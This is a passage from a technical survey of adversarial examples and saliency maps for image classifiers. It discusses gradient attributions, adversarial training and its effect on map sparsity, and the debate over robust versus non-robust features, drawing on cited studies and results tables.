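Adding g to every logit adds −∇g to the first term and (Σ pⱼ)∇g to the second. These additions cancel because the probabilities sum to 1. In the two-pixel example, the loss gradient for "cat" is (1 − p) · (−4, 0) before and after the change, where p is the probability of "cat". The difference between two logits is also unchanged, because g cancels in the subtraction.

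Unlike the logit shift, Shah and colleagues' objection applies to FGSM. Their main DiffROAR experiments used logit gradients, but they repeated the test with loss gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. The standard models' scores were again negative, this time for k below 30%, and the robust models' scores were again positive. The paper's proof of feature leakage is also about the loss gradient.

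Srinivas and Fleuret's second argument does cover loss gradients. Adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss hardly changes its value but can change its slope a lot. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(10,000x) for one pixel changes the loss by at most 0.001 and the slope by up to 10. This shows that such a ripple is possible, but not that trained networks have one. A ripple like this would also be easy to detect, because the predicted and actual rises in the loss would not match. For a step of 1/255, the extra slope would imply a rise of 0.039, but the ripple can contribute at most 0.002.

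### Changing the map without changing the prediction

An attacker can also target the saliency map instead of the label. Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly and searched for perturbations that changed the map but not the label. They limited every change to 8 brightness levels out of 255. As in PGD, they took small steps, 300 in all, each in the direction of the sign of a gradient, to maximise a measure of how much the map had changed, such as how far its centre had moved. In one case, they moved the map's focus from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, and the network still classified the image as "trailer truck".

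After random changes of the same size, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps changed much less, so a comparison of large regions should be less affected by random noise than a ranking of single pixels. The deliberate attacks changed the overall shape as well.

For a small perturbation δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the score. A linear classifier has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient map never changes. When a network's score is curved and the network has many inputs, small input changes with well-chosen signs can add up to a large change in the map, just as they do in the loss.

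Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that saliency maps are wrong. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity at one exact image, both before and after the perturbation. The two maps differ because the network's sensitivity differs between two nearly identical images. This supports using the gradient to measure sensitivity, but makes it harder to infer reliance from it. If the network keeps its answer for the same reasons, a map of what it relies on should not shift to a cloud.

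Methods that do not use gradients can be unstable too. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports that slight noise on handwritten digits hardly changed the predicted probability but greatly changed both the occlusion maps and the explanations from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's output on altered copies of the image.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that such tests blame the saliency method for the network's weakness, since two images that look alike to a person can still be very different to the network. They propose comparing saliency maps only between images that are close together and give the predicted class nearly the same logit, and they train an image generator to produce such pairs. But the logit-shift argument makes a single logit a questionable measure of similarity, because adding the same function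 to every logit would change which images count as similar without changing any prediction.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) try to make gradient maps more stable by training with a larger learning rate (bigger weight updates). In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, they prove, under idealised conditions, that this tends to produce a network whose output curves less as the image changes. They report that the maps become more stable with little extra computation, whereas penalising curvature directly makes training about four times slower.

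But a stable map can still be wrong. Shah and colleagues point out that a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable and would explain nothing. Feature leakage can also occur without instability, since the gradients in the example with five positions are identical for every image.

### Removing the region instead

Occlusion, which covers a region and measures the change in the output, is closer to the definition of reliance than the gradient is. It detects the saturated beak that the gradient misses. In the example with five positions, it correctly gives the empty positions a score of zero if the cover has the value 0. Any other value would add evidence for one class or the other.

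The choice of cover matters in practice. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven kinds of saliency map for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches 5% at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest, and computed the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A smaller area means that the map found patches that mattered to the model. They either filled the gaps with a very dark value, a very bright value or the darkest value in the scan, or used attention masking, which drops the patches from the transformer's calculation.

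| Ranking | Very dark | Very bright | Darkest in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With the very dark fill, every ranking scored about the same as a random order. The fill was outside the range of values in any test scan, so it probably disrupted the model wherever it was placed. With attention masking, the same maps clearly beat the random order. The order of the two best methods also reversed between fills, but their confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence.

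The study covers one model, with an accuracy of only 57%. Its preferred remedy also depends on the transformer's design, because an ordinary convolutional network has no equivalent way to leave out a patch. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy rather than in a logit, because adding the same function to every logit can alter the change in a logit by any amount.

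Retraining lets the network adapt to the fill, but the new network may use different information. Suppose a network recognises cars by their left headlight only. A perfect map would mark the left headlight, but a network retrained on images without it would learn to use the right one. Accuracy would hardly fall, so the map would score badly despite being correct. Cai and colleagues argue that ROAR wrongly requires a map to find every useful feature in the data, when it should find the ones the network uses.

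They identify a second fault in tests that rank pixels by signed scores. A pixel that counts against the predicted class gets a negative score, so it is not removed with the top pixels, even though it may carry a lot of information about the class. When they removed 90% of the pixels in order of signed score, plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) all did worse than a random order.

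Their alternative keeps the highest-ranked pixels, freezes the network's hidden layers and retrains only the final layer. This ties the test more closely to the original network and is about 100 times faster than full retraining. A companion test removes the pixels with the largest scores, ignoring sign. A good ranking should do better than a random order in the first test and worse in the second. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another collection of small photographs, only integrated gradients clearly met both conditions on all three.

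Integrated gradients comes first in Cai and colleagues' tests, as theory predicts, and they count this in favour of the tests. Their reasoning is partly circular, because the tests are meant to check whether the theory holds. In the same tests on a transformer trained on ImageNet, integrated gradients did no better than a random order.

Every test of which image regions a classifier relies on builds in some choice, such as the norm. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose that researchers report those assumptions alongside the map. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

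DiffROAR avoids the problem with signs because it ranks pixels only by the size of the slope. But it also retrains the networks, so its negative scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 could partly reflect information that only the retrained networks used. Freezing the hidden layers during retraining reduces that risk, and the plain gradient's ranking was still not clearly different from a random order on at least one of the three small datasets.

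## Does adversarial training make the gradient a better guide?

Adversarial training usually makes input gradients cleaner, and in several tests it makes them a better guide to what the trained model relies on. These gradients do not show what a standard model relies on, because adversarial training also changes which features the classifier uses. Training against L∞ attacks favours gradient maps with a few strong pixels, while training against L2 attacks does not.

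### An inner attack and an outer update

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the average loss low after an attacker has done the worst that ε allows to each image:

minimise over θ the average of [ max J(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Training alternates between an inner attack and an outer update. The attack holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss on each image in the batch. The update then holds the perturbed images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. Because the update changes the model, the next batch needs a new attack. The attack is usually PGD, which approximates the worst case. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, used 40 PGD steps on small images, so each update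 took 41 gradient computations instead of one.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training on a maxout network, giving equal weight to the loss on each original digit and the loss on its FGSM version. The network's error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error rate was slightly higher, at 19.6%, when the perturbations were computed on a network without this training. A gap in that direction can be a sign of gradient masking, although this one is small. Later researchers mostly switched to PGD, partly because one-step training can end in catastrophic overfitting.

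Adversarial training also changed the network's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues describe them as more localised and easier to interpret, but they judged this from pictures of the weights and did not measure it.

### Gradients that resemble the image

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made a similar observation in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the input for standard and robust models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The standard models' gradients looked like noise, while the robust models' gradients followed edges and other features that a person would notice. They did nothing to the gradients except rescale and clip them for display.

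They also ran PGD with limits far larger than those used in training, such as an L2 size of 40 instead of 1 on ImageNet. Attacks on standard models produced noisy versions of the original image, while attacks on robust models produced images that often looked like another class. Following a robust model's gradient therefore changed something recognisable even far from the starting point.

This resemblance does not depend on training against attacks. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found it in classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing, which combines a classifier's answers on many noisy copies of an image. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse by training classifiers directly to have such gradients, and the classifiers became more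 robust.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, put a number on the resemblance. If g is the gradient of the predicted class's logit, the alignment of image and gradient is

α(x) = |x · g| / ‖g‖₂

For the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.8), a gradient of (1, 0) gives an alignment of 0.6. A gradient of (3, 4), which points the same way as the image, gives 1, the highest possible value for an image of this length.

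For a two-class linear classifier with no constant term, the alignment α(x) equals the image's robustness, measured as its L2 distance to the decision boundary. A constant term b breaks this equality, because the distance becomes |x · g + b| / ‖g‖₂. A ReLU network has a similar term, which is constant within each linear piece but differs between pieces.

Etmann and colleagues tested the relationship between robustness and alignment on networks they had made robust by penalising the length of the loss gradient rather than by adversarial training. Median alignment rose with median robustness among their ImageNet networks, while among their MNIST networks it rose and then levelled off. Within a single ImageNet network, however, they found no correlation between an image's robustness and its alignment, so a well-aligned map is little help in judging how secure that particular prediction is.

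A gradient can also have high alignment without highlighting the object. The formula compares the gradient with the whole image, so a gradient that traced the background could score well. The score also depends on the pixel scale, since adding a constant to every pixel changes x · g. Etmann and colleagues themselves warn against treating alignment and interpretability as the same thing.

### Why the noise disappears

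A possible reason for the cleaner gradients is that most directions in pixel space lead away from anything that looks like a photograph. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, split the gradient into a part along realistic changes to the image and a part at right angles to it:

‖g‖² = ‖g_on‖² + ‖g_off‖²

A penalty on the gradient's length treats its realistic and unrealistic parts alike. But a classifier needs the realistic part to tell real images apart, and it can lose the unrealistic part without making more mistakes on them. Training should therefore shrink the unrealistic part first.

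In the ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, the output became less sensitive to unrealistic changes as the robustness penalty grew, while its sensitivity to realistic ones stayed about the same. With a still larger penalty, sensitivity to realistic changes fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply.

Srinivas and colleagues also compared each gradient with an image generator's estimate of the change most likely to make the picture more typical. The similarity peaked at an intermediate level of robustness, so more adversarial training does not always give a better map. A decline in accuracy is a warning that the training has gone too far.

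They do not prove that robust training must remove the unrealistic part. Their theory also predicts a clean map of the object only if the rest of the image is unrelated to the class. When backgrounds carry information about the class, the gradient of even the best possible classifier may highlight them.

### How the training norm shapes the map

A linear classifier shows exactly what the norm does. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the score be w · x + b, so that the gradient of the score is w for every image. The ordinary loss is h(−y(w · x + b)), where h is an increasing function such as log(1 + eᶻ). The best L∞ attack is δ = −yε · sign(w), which lowers y(w · x + b) by ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

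h(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b))

Every unit of absolute weight now costs ε, whichever pixel it belongs to. A single training update moves each weight in proportion to

h′ · (y · xᵢ − ε · sign(wᵢ))

where h′ is the slope of h. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, call the average of y · xᵢ the strength of a feature, after centring the data. Suppose three pixels have strengths of 0.5, 0.08 and 0.02, all three weights are positive, and ε is 0.1. If h′ is the same for every image, the average updates are proportional to 0.4, −0.02 and −0.08. The first weight grows and the other two shrink towards zero, whereas without the attack all three would grow. Chalasani and colleagues prove a version of this for groups of features that are independent of the rest once the label is known.

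The formula resembles L1 weight decay, a standard penalty that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that adversarial training instead puts the penalty inside h, so it fades once the classifier is confidently right. In their maxout networks, adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, but even an L1 weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too large for the network to fit its training data.

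For attacks under other norms, the dual norm of w replaces ‖w‖₁. Suppose a pixel on the object and a pixel in the background always carry the same signal, at strength 1 on the object and 0.8 in the background. Any weights w₁ (object) and w₂ (background) with w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1 then give the same score on every ordinary image. Among these, adversarial training favors the pair with the smallest dual norm.

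| Norm of the training attack | Norm of w that training keeps small | Weight on the object pixel | Weight on the background pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | L1 | 1 | 0 |
| L2 | L2 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| L1 | L∞ | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The three classifiers agree on all ordinary images, but the first one's gradient map shows only the object, the second's shows mostly the object, and the third's shows the object and background equally. Each map accurately shows how its classifier weights the pixels. The background may still carry information about the class even though it is blank in the first map.

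Chalasani and colleagues compared L∞ adversarial training with L1 weight decay at similar accuracy on ordinary images. For logistic regression, both made integrated gradients maps sparser by nearly the same amount. For convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, adversarial training produced much sparser maps than weight decay, so sparse weights alone don't explain the sparser maps in deep networks.

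### A theorem for two-layer networks

In October 2026, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the argument to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They study training that minimises

average loss + ε · V(f) + λ · (sum of squared weights) / 2

V(f) measures how far an attacker can push the output f towards the wrong class, averaged over the training images and divided by ε. The last term is ordinary weight decay.

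The theorem describes what happens as the number of training images and hidden units grows without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero. The ratio λ/ε must approach a positive number, α, and ε must not shrink too fast. One permitted choice is n hidden units for n images, with ε = λ = n^(−1/3), which is 0.01 for a million images. Some subsequence of the resulting classifiers then approaches one that has the lowest possible loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises

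average of ‖∇f(x)‖_q + α · C(f)

where the q-norm is the dual of the attack's norm and C(f) measures how large the weights must be to represent f. Under L∞ attacks, training therefore selects a classifier partly for the small L1 norm of its gradients. For a linear classifier, the expression reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂.

The theorem proves that training favours sparse gradients, but it sets no minimum on how sparse they will be. It assumes that training comes very close to the best possible solution, that the loss does not change too abruptly with the output, and that a classifier that always gives the same answer does worse than the best one. It also assumes that the data have a continuous density that is positive everywhere in the input space. Photographs violate this last condition, since almost every random array of pixels looks like static. The theorem's objective matches the usual form of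 adversarial training only for particular loss functions, which do not include cross-entropy, the most common loss for image classifiers.

Lunk and colleagues therefore checked the prediction on larger networks with ordinary adversarial training. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, five times at each of several values of ε, and examined existing ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. In both cases, a larger training ε gave gradients with a smaller average L1 norm and more slopes below any given threshold. This was true even at small values of ε that hardly affected accuracy on ordinary images.

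Counting slopes below a threshold can mislead, because shrinking every slope by the same factor raises the count without changing the pattern. Hoyer sparsity avoids this:

(√n − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√n − 1)

Hoyer sparsity is 0 when all n slopes have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. For the gradient (6, −3, 2, 0), it is (2 − 11/7) / (2 − 1), or about 0.43. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the training ε for both ResNets.

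A separate experiment supports the link to the L∞ norm. On CIFAR-10, L2 adversarial training lowered the L1 norm of the gradients but did not raise their Hoyer sparsity, which fell slightly as ε grew. Weight decay alone had little effect.

The increase in sparsity can be modest. For two-layer networks that distinguish frogs from ships, Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training and 0.20 after adversarial training. An array of normally distributed random numbers would also score about 0.2. In the ImageNet network examined most closely, very few slopes were exactly zero, although many were close.

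### Stability and a smoothing remedy

In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues asked whether the sparser maps are also more stable. They compared standard models, models trained against L∞ attacks, and adversarially trained models with an added smoothing block. The block takes the output of an early layer, blurs each channel with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter, recombines the channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original output. This is meant to suppress rapid variation inside the network that would otherwise reach the gradient.

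The table gives results for the plain gradient of the predicted class's logit. ImageNette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The Gini index, another measure of sparsity, approaches 1 when a single pixel dominates.

| Images | Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Gini index | Output-side instability | Faithfulness (ROAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Standard | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
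| Fashion MNIST | Robust | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion MNIST | Robust, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Standard | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette | Robust | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
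| ImageNette | Robust, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

One test of how stable the maps are when the input changes added random noise that left the prediction unchanged, then compared the maps before and after. Adversarial training made the maps more stable on all three datasets, and smoothing helped further.

However, output-side instability got worse. This score is the largest ratio of the relative change in the map to the change in the logits, taken over nearby images with the same predicted label. A high score means the map can change a lot while the logits barely change.

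Part of the increase may come from how the score is calculated. Suppose a small change to the image alters the map by 10% in both models, but shifts the logits by 0.5 in the standard model and 0.1 in the robust one. The ratio of map change to logit change is then five times as high for the robust model, only because its logits change less. The score also divides the change at each pixel by the original slope, so the many near-zero slopes in a sparse map can inflate the score.

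Smoothing reversed about two thirds of the increase on Fashion MNIST and more than three quarters on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. It also lowered accuracy on ImageNette by four points. With a mean or median filter instead of a Gaussian, instability on ImageNette fell to 2.52 and 2.55, below the standard model's 2.74. But on Fashion MNIST, both filters made integrated gradients less stable than adversarial training alone did. The best filter therefore depends on the dataset and the kind of map.

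### Clean maps and faithful maps

A sparse map can be wrong, since a map that marked one random pixel would have a nearly perfect Gini index. Bhusal and colleagues tested faithfulness with ROAD, which removes pixels in the order given by the map and replaces them with noisy blends of their neighbours. A higher score means that the prediction gets worse after fewer pixels are removed.

Sparsity and faithfulness did not change together. On Fashion MNIST, adversarial training raised the Gini index (sparsity) from 0.54 to 0.74, while the ROAD score (faithfulness) went from 0.22 to 0.21. On ImageNette, smoothing raised the ROAD score from 0.13 to 0.19 with almost no change in sparsity. ROAD scores should be compared between models with some care, because one model may be less affected by missing pixels than another.

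Shah and colleagues' tests give better evidence that robust gradients are faithful, because the results don't depend on how tidy the map looks. The robust models had positive DiffROAR scores, and their gradients avoided the uninformative block.

People tend to trust a model's classification more when the map is tidier. Bhusal and colleagues showed maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who rated how much each map made them trust the model's classification. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 2.02 for the standard models, 3.08 for the robust ones and 3.14 for the smoothed ones. The maps came from the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, so the students placed more trust in models that were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. They also had no independent way to tell which pixels a model had used.

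A map can be clear even for a class that is not in the picture. For a photograph of a hummingbird, Lunk and colleagues computed the gradients of the "goldfish" and "tennis ball" logits. The robust models' maps for these classes were again sparser and more structured than the standard model's.

### A robust model is a different model

Even a faithful map of a robust model describes only that model. Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial problem in which the standard and robust models use entirely different features. One feature matches the label, +1 or −1, in 95% of cases. Each of the other features is almost pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above or below zero, depending on the label.

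With 10,000 weak features whose averages are 0.04 or −0.04 depending on the class, a classifier that averages them all and ignores the strong feature is right more than 99.99% of the time. An L∞ attack with ε = 0.08 moves every weak feature's average to the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls almost to zero. Adversarial training yields a classifier that relies on the strong feature and is 95% accurate with or without the attack. The first classifier's gradient is spread evenly over the 10,000 weak features. The second's is concentrated on the strong feature, so it would be misleading as an explanation of the first classifier, which ignores that feature.

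Adversarial training changes real classifiers too. In Bhusal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the accuracy gap between the standard and robust models means they labeled at least a tenth of the test images differently. Earlier work that Bhusal and colleagues cite found that robust models also rely more on shape.

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) evaluated twenty adversarially trained models on five benchmarks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than standard models did. The effect was stronger after L2 training than after L∞ training. Moayeri and colleagues' earlier study, which added noise to objects and backgrounds, also found that adversarial training increased ResNets' sensitivity to the background relative to the object.

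The two-pixel example suggests why. Under an L2 limit, if a classifier also uses the background, the attacker has to divide a limited amount of change between the two pixels. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker can change both pixels by the full amount, so spreading the weight offers no protection. L∞ training moves weight to the background only if the signal is stronger there than on the object. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi derived the same pattern for linear regression. They also found that a misleading link between background and class can improve robustness to attacks, as long as the link still holds in the test images.

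This is consistent with Shah and colleagues' result, because their uninformative block was unrelated to the class, whereas real backgrounds are often related to it. Adversarial training can remove a classifier's sensitivity to uninformative regions while increasing its reliance on regions that are predictive but misleading.

A robust model's map can still suggest which regions to test in a standard model, but the test has to use the standard model's own output.

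## Which visual features does adversarial sensitivity reveal?

Adversarial perturbations often contain faint patterns that help predict the label, but some only exploit quirks of one trained network. We can't distinguish these cases from a gradient map alone, because it shows where a classifier is sensitive but not which features it responds to there. A bright patch over a dog's head could reflect the outline of an ear, the texture of the fur, or a fine ripple that people wouldn't notice. To identify the features, researchers have trained new networks on the perturbations, altered images to weaken one kind of pattern, and measured how much fine detail the perturbations contain.

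### Features that predict the label but are easy to change

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f adjusted to average zero, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust, as are the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem.

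Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. Ilyas and colleagues therefore argue that classifiers learn non-robust features and that attacks work by changing them. Their main experiment has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50.
2. Give each training image a target class, and perturb the image slightly until the network predicts that class.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class. A photograph that still looks like a dog may now carry the label "cat".
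4. Train a new network on these images and labels alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary images with correct labels.

The target class was either random or set by a fixed rule, such as always using the next class in the list. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
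| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target class set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence because, under the fixed rule, everything a person can see in the training images matches the wrong label. A network that learned only from visible content would call every dog a cat and score close to zero on ordinary images. The new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, so it must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also applies to unperturbed images.

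Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by perturbations computed on the ResNet-50. This fits the idea that different networks pick up the same non-robust features.

### Flaws in a single network

In one of several replies published in August 2019, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a weakness in the random-target version, which is that a perturbation can also carry a faint trace of a robust feature. A linear classifier that used only provably robust features, trained on the random-target images, reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 10% for guessing. On the fixed-rule images it reached 6.81%, so robust features do not explain that result.

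The perturbations may not be necessary. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) briefly trained a ResNet-18 and collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong. He then trained a new network on those unaltered images, using the first network's wrong predictions as labels. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concluded that the labels pass on what the first network had learned. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this restates their own point, because a network can only pass on something that works on new images if its features are useful.

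Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that do not contain such features. The attack fools one network, f, while keeping ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, correct. It minimises

J(f, x′, t) + average of J(fᵢ, x′, y)

where t is the target class and y the correct one. The first column below gives the share of perturbed images that a freshly trained network also assigned to the target class. The second gives the accuracy on ordinary images after the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule.

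| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞, 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞, 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, L2, 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, L2, 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Nakkiran's attack fooled the network it targeted at least 98.6% of the time, but a new network trained on the resulting adversarial examples learned nothing useful. L2 perturbations from PGD transferred better than L∞ ones, but they also had a greater Euclidean length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the norm.

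Nakkiran also showed that a classifier can be fragile when the data contain no fragile features. Each image was all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task, but a ResNet-18 that had memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every test image at ε = 0.01. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such flaws exist and said they had claimed only that features cause some of the vulnerability.

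### How often each kind occurs

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues measured how common each kind is. They first repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with a fixed rule. With non-transferable perturbations, the figures were 11.3% and 7.8%.

They then scored each successful attack by how much it changed the output of four other networks, which differed from the target network only in their random starting weights. A score of 1 means that their output changed as much as it does between two ordinary images from the two classes. A score near 0 means that the perturbation hardly changed their output, so Crawford and colleagues call it a bug. The table shows the share of successful 100-step PGD attacks that scored below 0.1 on ResNet-50 networks.

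| ε (L∞) | Standard model, accuracy | Standard model, share of bugs | Robust model, accuracy | Robust model, share of bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Most successful attacks exploit bugs when the perturbation is small and features when it is larger. Gradient maps describe infinitesimal perturbations, so if this trend continues below 1/255, much of a standard model's map may reflect accidents of a single training run. This is an extrapolation, because the trend is measured only on attacks that changed the label, and very small attacks succeed only on images already close to a decision boundary.

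Two checks follow from these experiments. One is to train the network several times from different random starts and keep only the sensitive regions that all the copies share. The other is to apply the small flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to the adversarial examples. In Crawford and colleagues' test, 85.7% of the deliberately non-transferable examples went back to their original label after such changes, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples at 16/255.

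### How useful are non-robust features?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether features are real if only a classifier trained on labelled images can use them. They extracted non-robust features from ordinary classifiers, built training images from them, and used these images in three kinds of training that need no labels, such as filling in hidden patches. They then measured accuracy as a share of what the same method achieves with natural images. The CIFAR-10 tests covered these three methods and ordinary training with labels. For the worst of the four methods, the share was 31% for non-robust features and 79% for robust ones.

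Li and colleagues describe non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This limits what we can learn about the images from these features, but not what we can learn about a classifier trained with labels, since it uses them anyway. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment on medical data and finds useful non-robust features there too.

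The 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues also reported that ordinary training gives a robust network when it uses images built to contain mainly the features of a robust model. Crawford and colleagues later found that such a network kept 42.2% accuracy at a perturbation size of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Attacks on it mostly changed non-robust features, which it had apparently learned from the supposedly robust images.

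### Texture and shape

Texture and shape are more familiar terms for describing what a network responds to. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflict, using software to repaint one picture with the surface patterns of another. A ResNet-50 labelled a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Training the ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings raised its figure to 81%, so a convolutional design does not force a network to prefer texture.

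Zhang and Zhu (2019) asked in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* whether adversarial training has a similar effect. They trained ResNet-18 networks on Caltech-256, which contains photographs of everyday objects, and tested them on three kinds of altered image. Repainting replaces the texture. Saturation pushes every pixel value towards 0 or 1, which removes much of the texture but keeps the outlines. Shuffling cuts the image into a grid and rearranges the pieces, which keeps local texture but breaks up the shape. The table counts only images the network classified correctly before the change.

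| Training | Repainted | Saturated | Shuffled, 2 × 2 | Shuffled, 4 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 20.0% | 84.8% | 51.5% |
| Ordinary, underfit | 9.8% | 23.1% | 75.6% | 33.4% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 21.2% | 43.4% | 64.5% | 22.9% |
| PGD, L∞, 8/255 | 19.8% | 51.9% | 58.1% | 20.1% |
| PGD, L2, ε = 12 | 20.1% | 50.8% | 58.3% | 21.0% |

The underfit network, a control, had about the same low accuracy on ordinary photographs as the most robust networks, but it did not tolerate saturation as well as they did. Adversarial training therefore made the networks depend less on texture and more on how the parts of an object fit together. The advantage on repainted images is small here but was larger on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of smaller photographs (18.8% for L∞ training against 7.3% for ordinary training).

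The choice of norm made almost no difference. The L∞ and L2 networks in the last two rows were about equally robust to PGD, and their results differed by at most about one percentage point.

However, a preference for shape does not guarantee robustness. On Tiny ImageNet, the network trained with FGSM at 8/255 had 0.01% accuracy under PGD, which looks like catastrophic overfitting. It still classified 15.1% of repainted images correctly, twice the rate of the ordinary network.

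### The texture claim revised

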